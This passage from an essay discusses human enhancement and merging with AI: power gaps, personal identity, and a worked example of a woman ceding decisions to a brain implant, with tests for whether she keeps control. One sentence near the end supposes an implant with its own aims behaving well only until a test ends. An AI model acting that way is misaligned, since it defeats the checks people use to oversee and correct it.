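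Buterin accepts that enhancement could give powerful people further advantages. He says a similar gap already exists between people who can and cannot use ChatGPT, and that independent superintelligent machines would make all these problems worse. He may be right about the machines, but people can share a chatbot or learn to use it in an afternoon. An advantage built into someone's brain would be harder to share or take away.

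His experience with Ethereum also suggests that power does not spread out by itself. The network depends on several competing programs, and its community worries when one becomes dominant. The leading program's share fell from above 70 per cent to below 45, but Buterin says this happened only because people worked together to reduce it. A society that wanted to prevent an enhanced elite would need a similar effort, with much more at stake.

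Unenhanced people would depend on how enhanced people treated them. Vinge attributes to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule" that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. An enhanced person might have a selfish reason to follow it if still more capable minds could appear later, but only if those minds cared about her example and followed it. Vinge admits that most of his friends do not believe in the rule because it is so hard to explain what anyone gains by it.

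In the kindest future Vinge imagined, people who stayed unenhanced might be given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. They would live well without necessarily being in control. Enhancement would keep humanity as a whole in control only if the unenhanced majority could still overrule the enhanced, or if nearly everyone who wanted enhancement could have it. Otherwise only a minority would stay in control.

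Another danger is that if everyone enhanced at once, employers might come to expect implants, and people who refused them might be unable to find work. Refusing would still be legal, but people would be much less free to do it in practice, which is a poor result for transhumanists who value self-direction.

### Whether it would still be the same person

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge, Alexander Chislenko observed that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement. He called this "death forward". He thought the problem was subjective, and his solution was to "junk the outdated concept of static identity, and think of yourself as a process".

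This is a reasonable way to think about an ordinary life. A woman of seventy has little in common with the child she was, but a continuous series of experiences and decisions connects them. However, it is an incomplete guide to control. If farmers gradually clear a forest and plant wheat, the change is continuous, but the forest does not survive. To tell whether a person has kept control of her own transformation, we also need to know what drives it and whether she could have stopped it.

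Chislenko imagined a future made up of "teleological threads", chains of systems that create one another for a series of purposes, each put together from temporary parts. Such a thread could carry out human purposes for a long time, but it might contain nobody who could reconsider them.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in her book *Artificial You* (2019), doubts that people would survive merging with AI. Nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they cannot, someone who replaced the relevant parts of her brain with chips would stop having experiences, even if her body went on talking and behaving as before. Even if they can, the resulting conscious being might be someone else. Schneider does not prove that merging would kill people, but she shows that they would risk death, because these questions about consciousness and identity are unsolved.

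Suppose her fears are justified but the successor faithfully carries out the original person's wishes. The future would then turn out as that person wanted, much as a will directs an estate after a death. But it would be strange to say the original person was in control, because they could no longer change their mind, and people who want to stay in control usually want to survive as well.

Adding machine parts while keeping the whole brain would avoid much of this danger, because the parts that support experience would remain. This would be the safest way to preserve the person, but it would also make keeping pace hardest, because the slow biological brain would have to supervise the fast machine parts.

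### Handing over a tenth of one's decisions each year

Suppose a woman named Anna makes 100 decisions a day, and each year she hands ten of them to a machine part connected to her brain. The part makes ten decisions in the time she used to spend on one. For example, it adjusts her investments throughout the day instead of once.

| Years since she began | Anna's decisions per day | Machine part's decisions per day | Anna's share |
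|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 2 | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| 5 | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 9 | 10 | 900 | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

After five years, Anna still makes half of the decisions she used to make, but she makes a minority of all decisions after only one year. If she instead handed over a tenth of her remaining decisions each year, she would still make 35 per cent of her original decisions after ten years and would never reach zero. The table cannot show when she loses control, because control does not depend on how many decisions she makes.

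Whether Anna stays in control depends much more on which decisions she keeps than on how many. If she keeps the decisions about her aims and about what the machine part may do, she could still be in control in the ninth year with 1 per cent of the total, just as a head of government can be in control while making a tiny fraction of a government's decisions. But if in the first year she lets the machine part decide which decisions to take over next, she may lose control while she still makes 90 of them herself. She loses control when she can no longer take back a decision she has handed over, and this can happen without any change in the machine. For example, she may forget how to do the work, or come to depend on a job that nobody can do unaided.

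To look for signs of this, Anna could write down her own recommendations on important matters before seeing the machine part's. If the two differ and hers sometimes prevail for reasons she can explain, she is probably still in charge. If they never differ, she can conclude less, because the machine part may have either learned her wishes or shaped them. She could also switch it off for one week a year to see whether she can still run her life, and whether any reasons she has for switching it back on would have made sense to her before she first used it.

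The week without the implant would reveal dependence, but a machine part with aims of its own might behave well until the test was over. To detect a slow change in her values, Anna could write down at the start what she would never agree to and give the list to a friend who has no implant. Every year, the friend could compare the list with Anna's conduct. Some differences would be real growth that the younger Anna had not foreseen, so the two would have to discuss each one. After enough years, the friend might not be able to follow Anna's explanations.

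If everyone followed Anna's example at the same pace, no one would have unenhanced friends left to ask. Society would have to arrange for some people to change later than others, and give them the power to stop the process. Competition would also discourage the annual test, though perhaps not by much. A week is about 2 per cent of a year, and most people could give up that much time if their rivals had to do the same.
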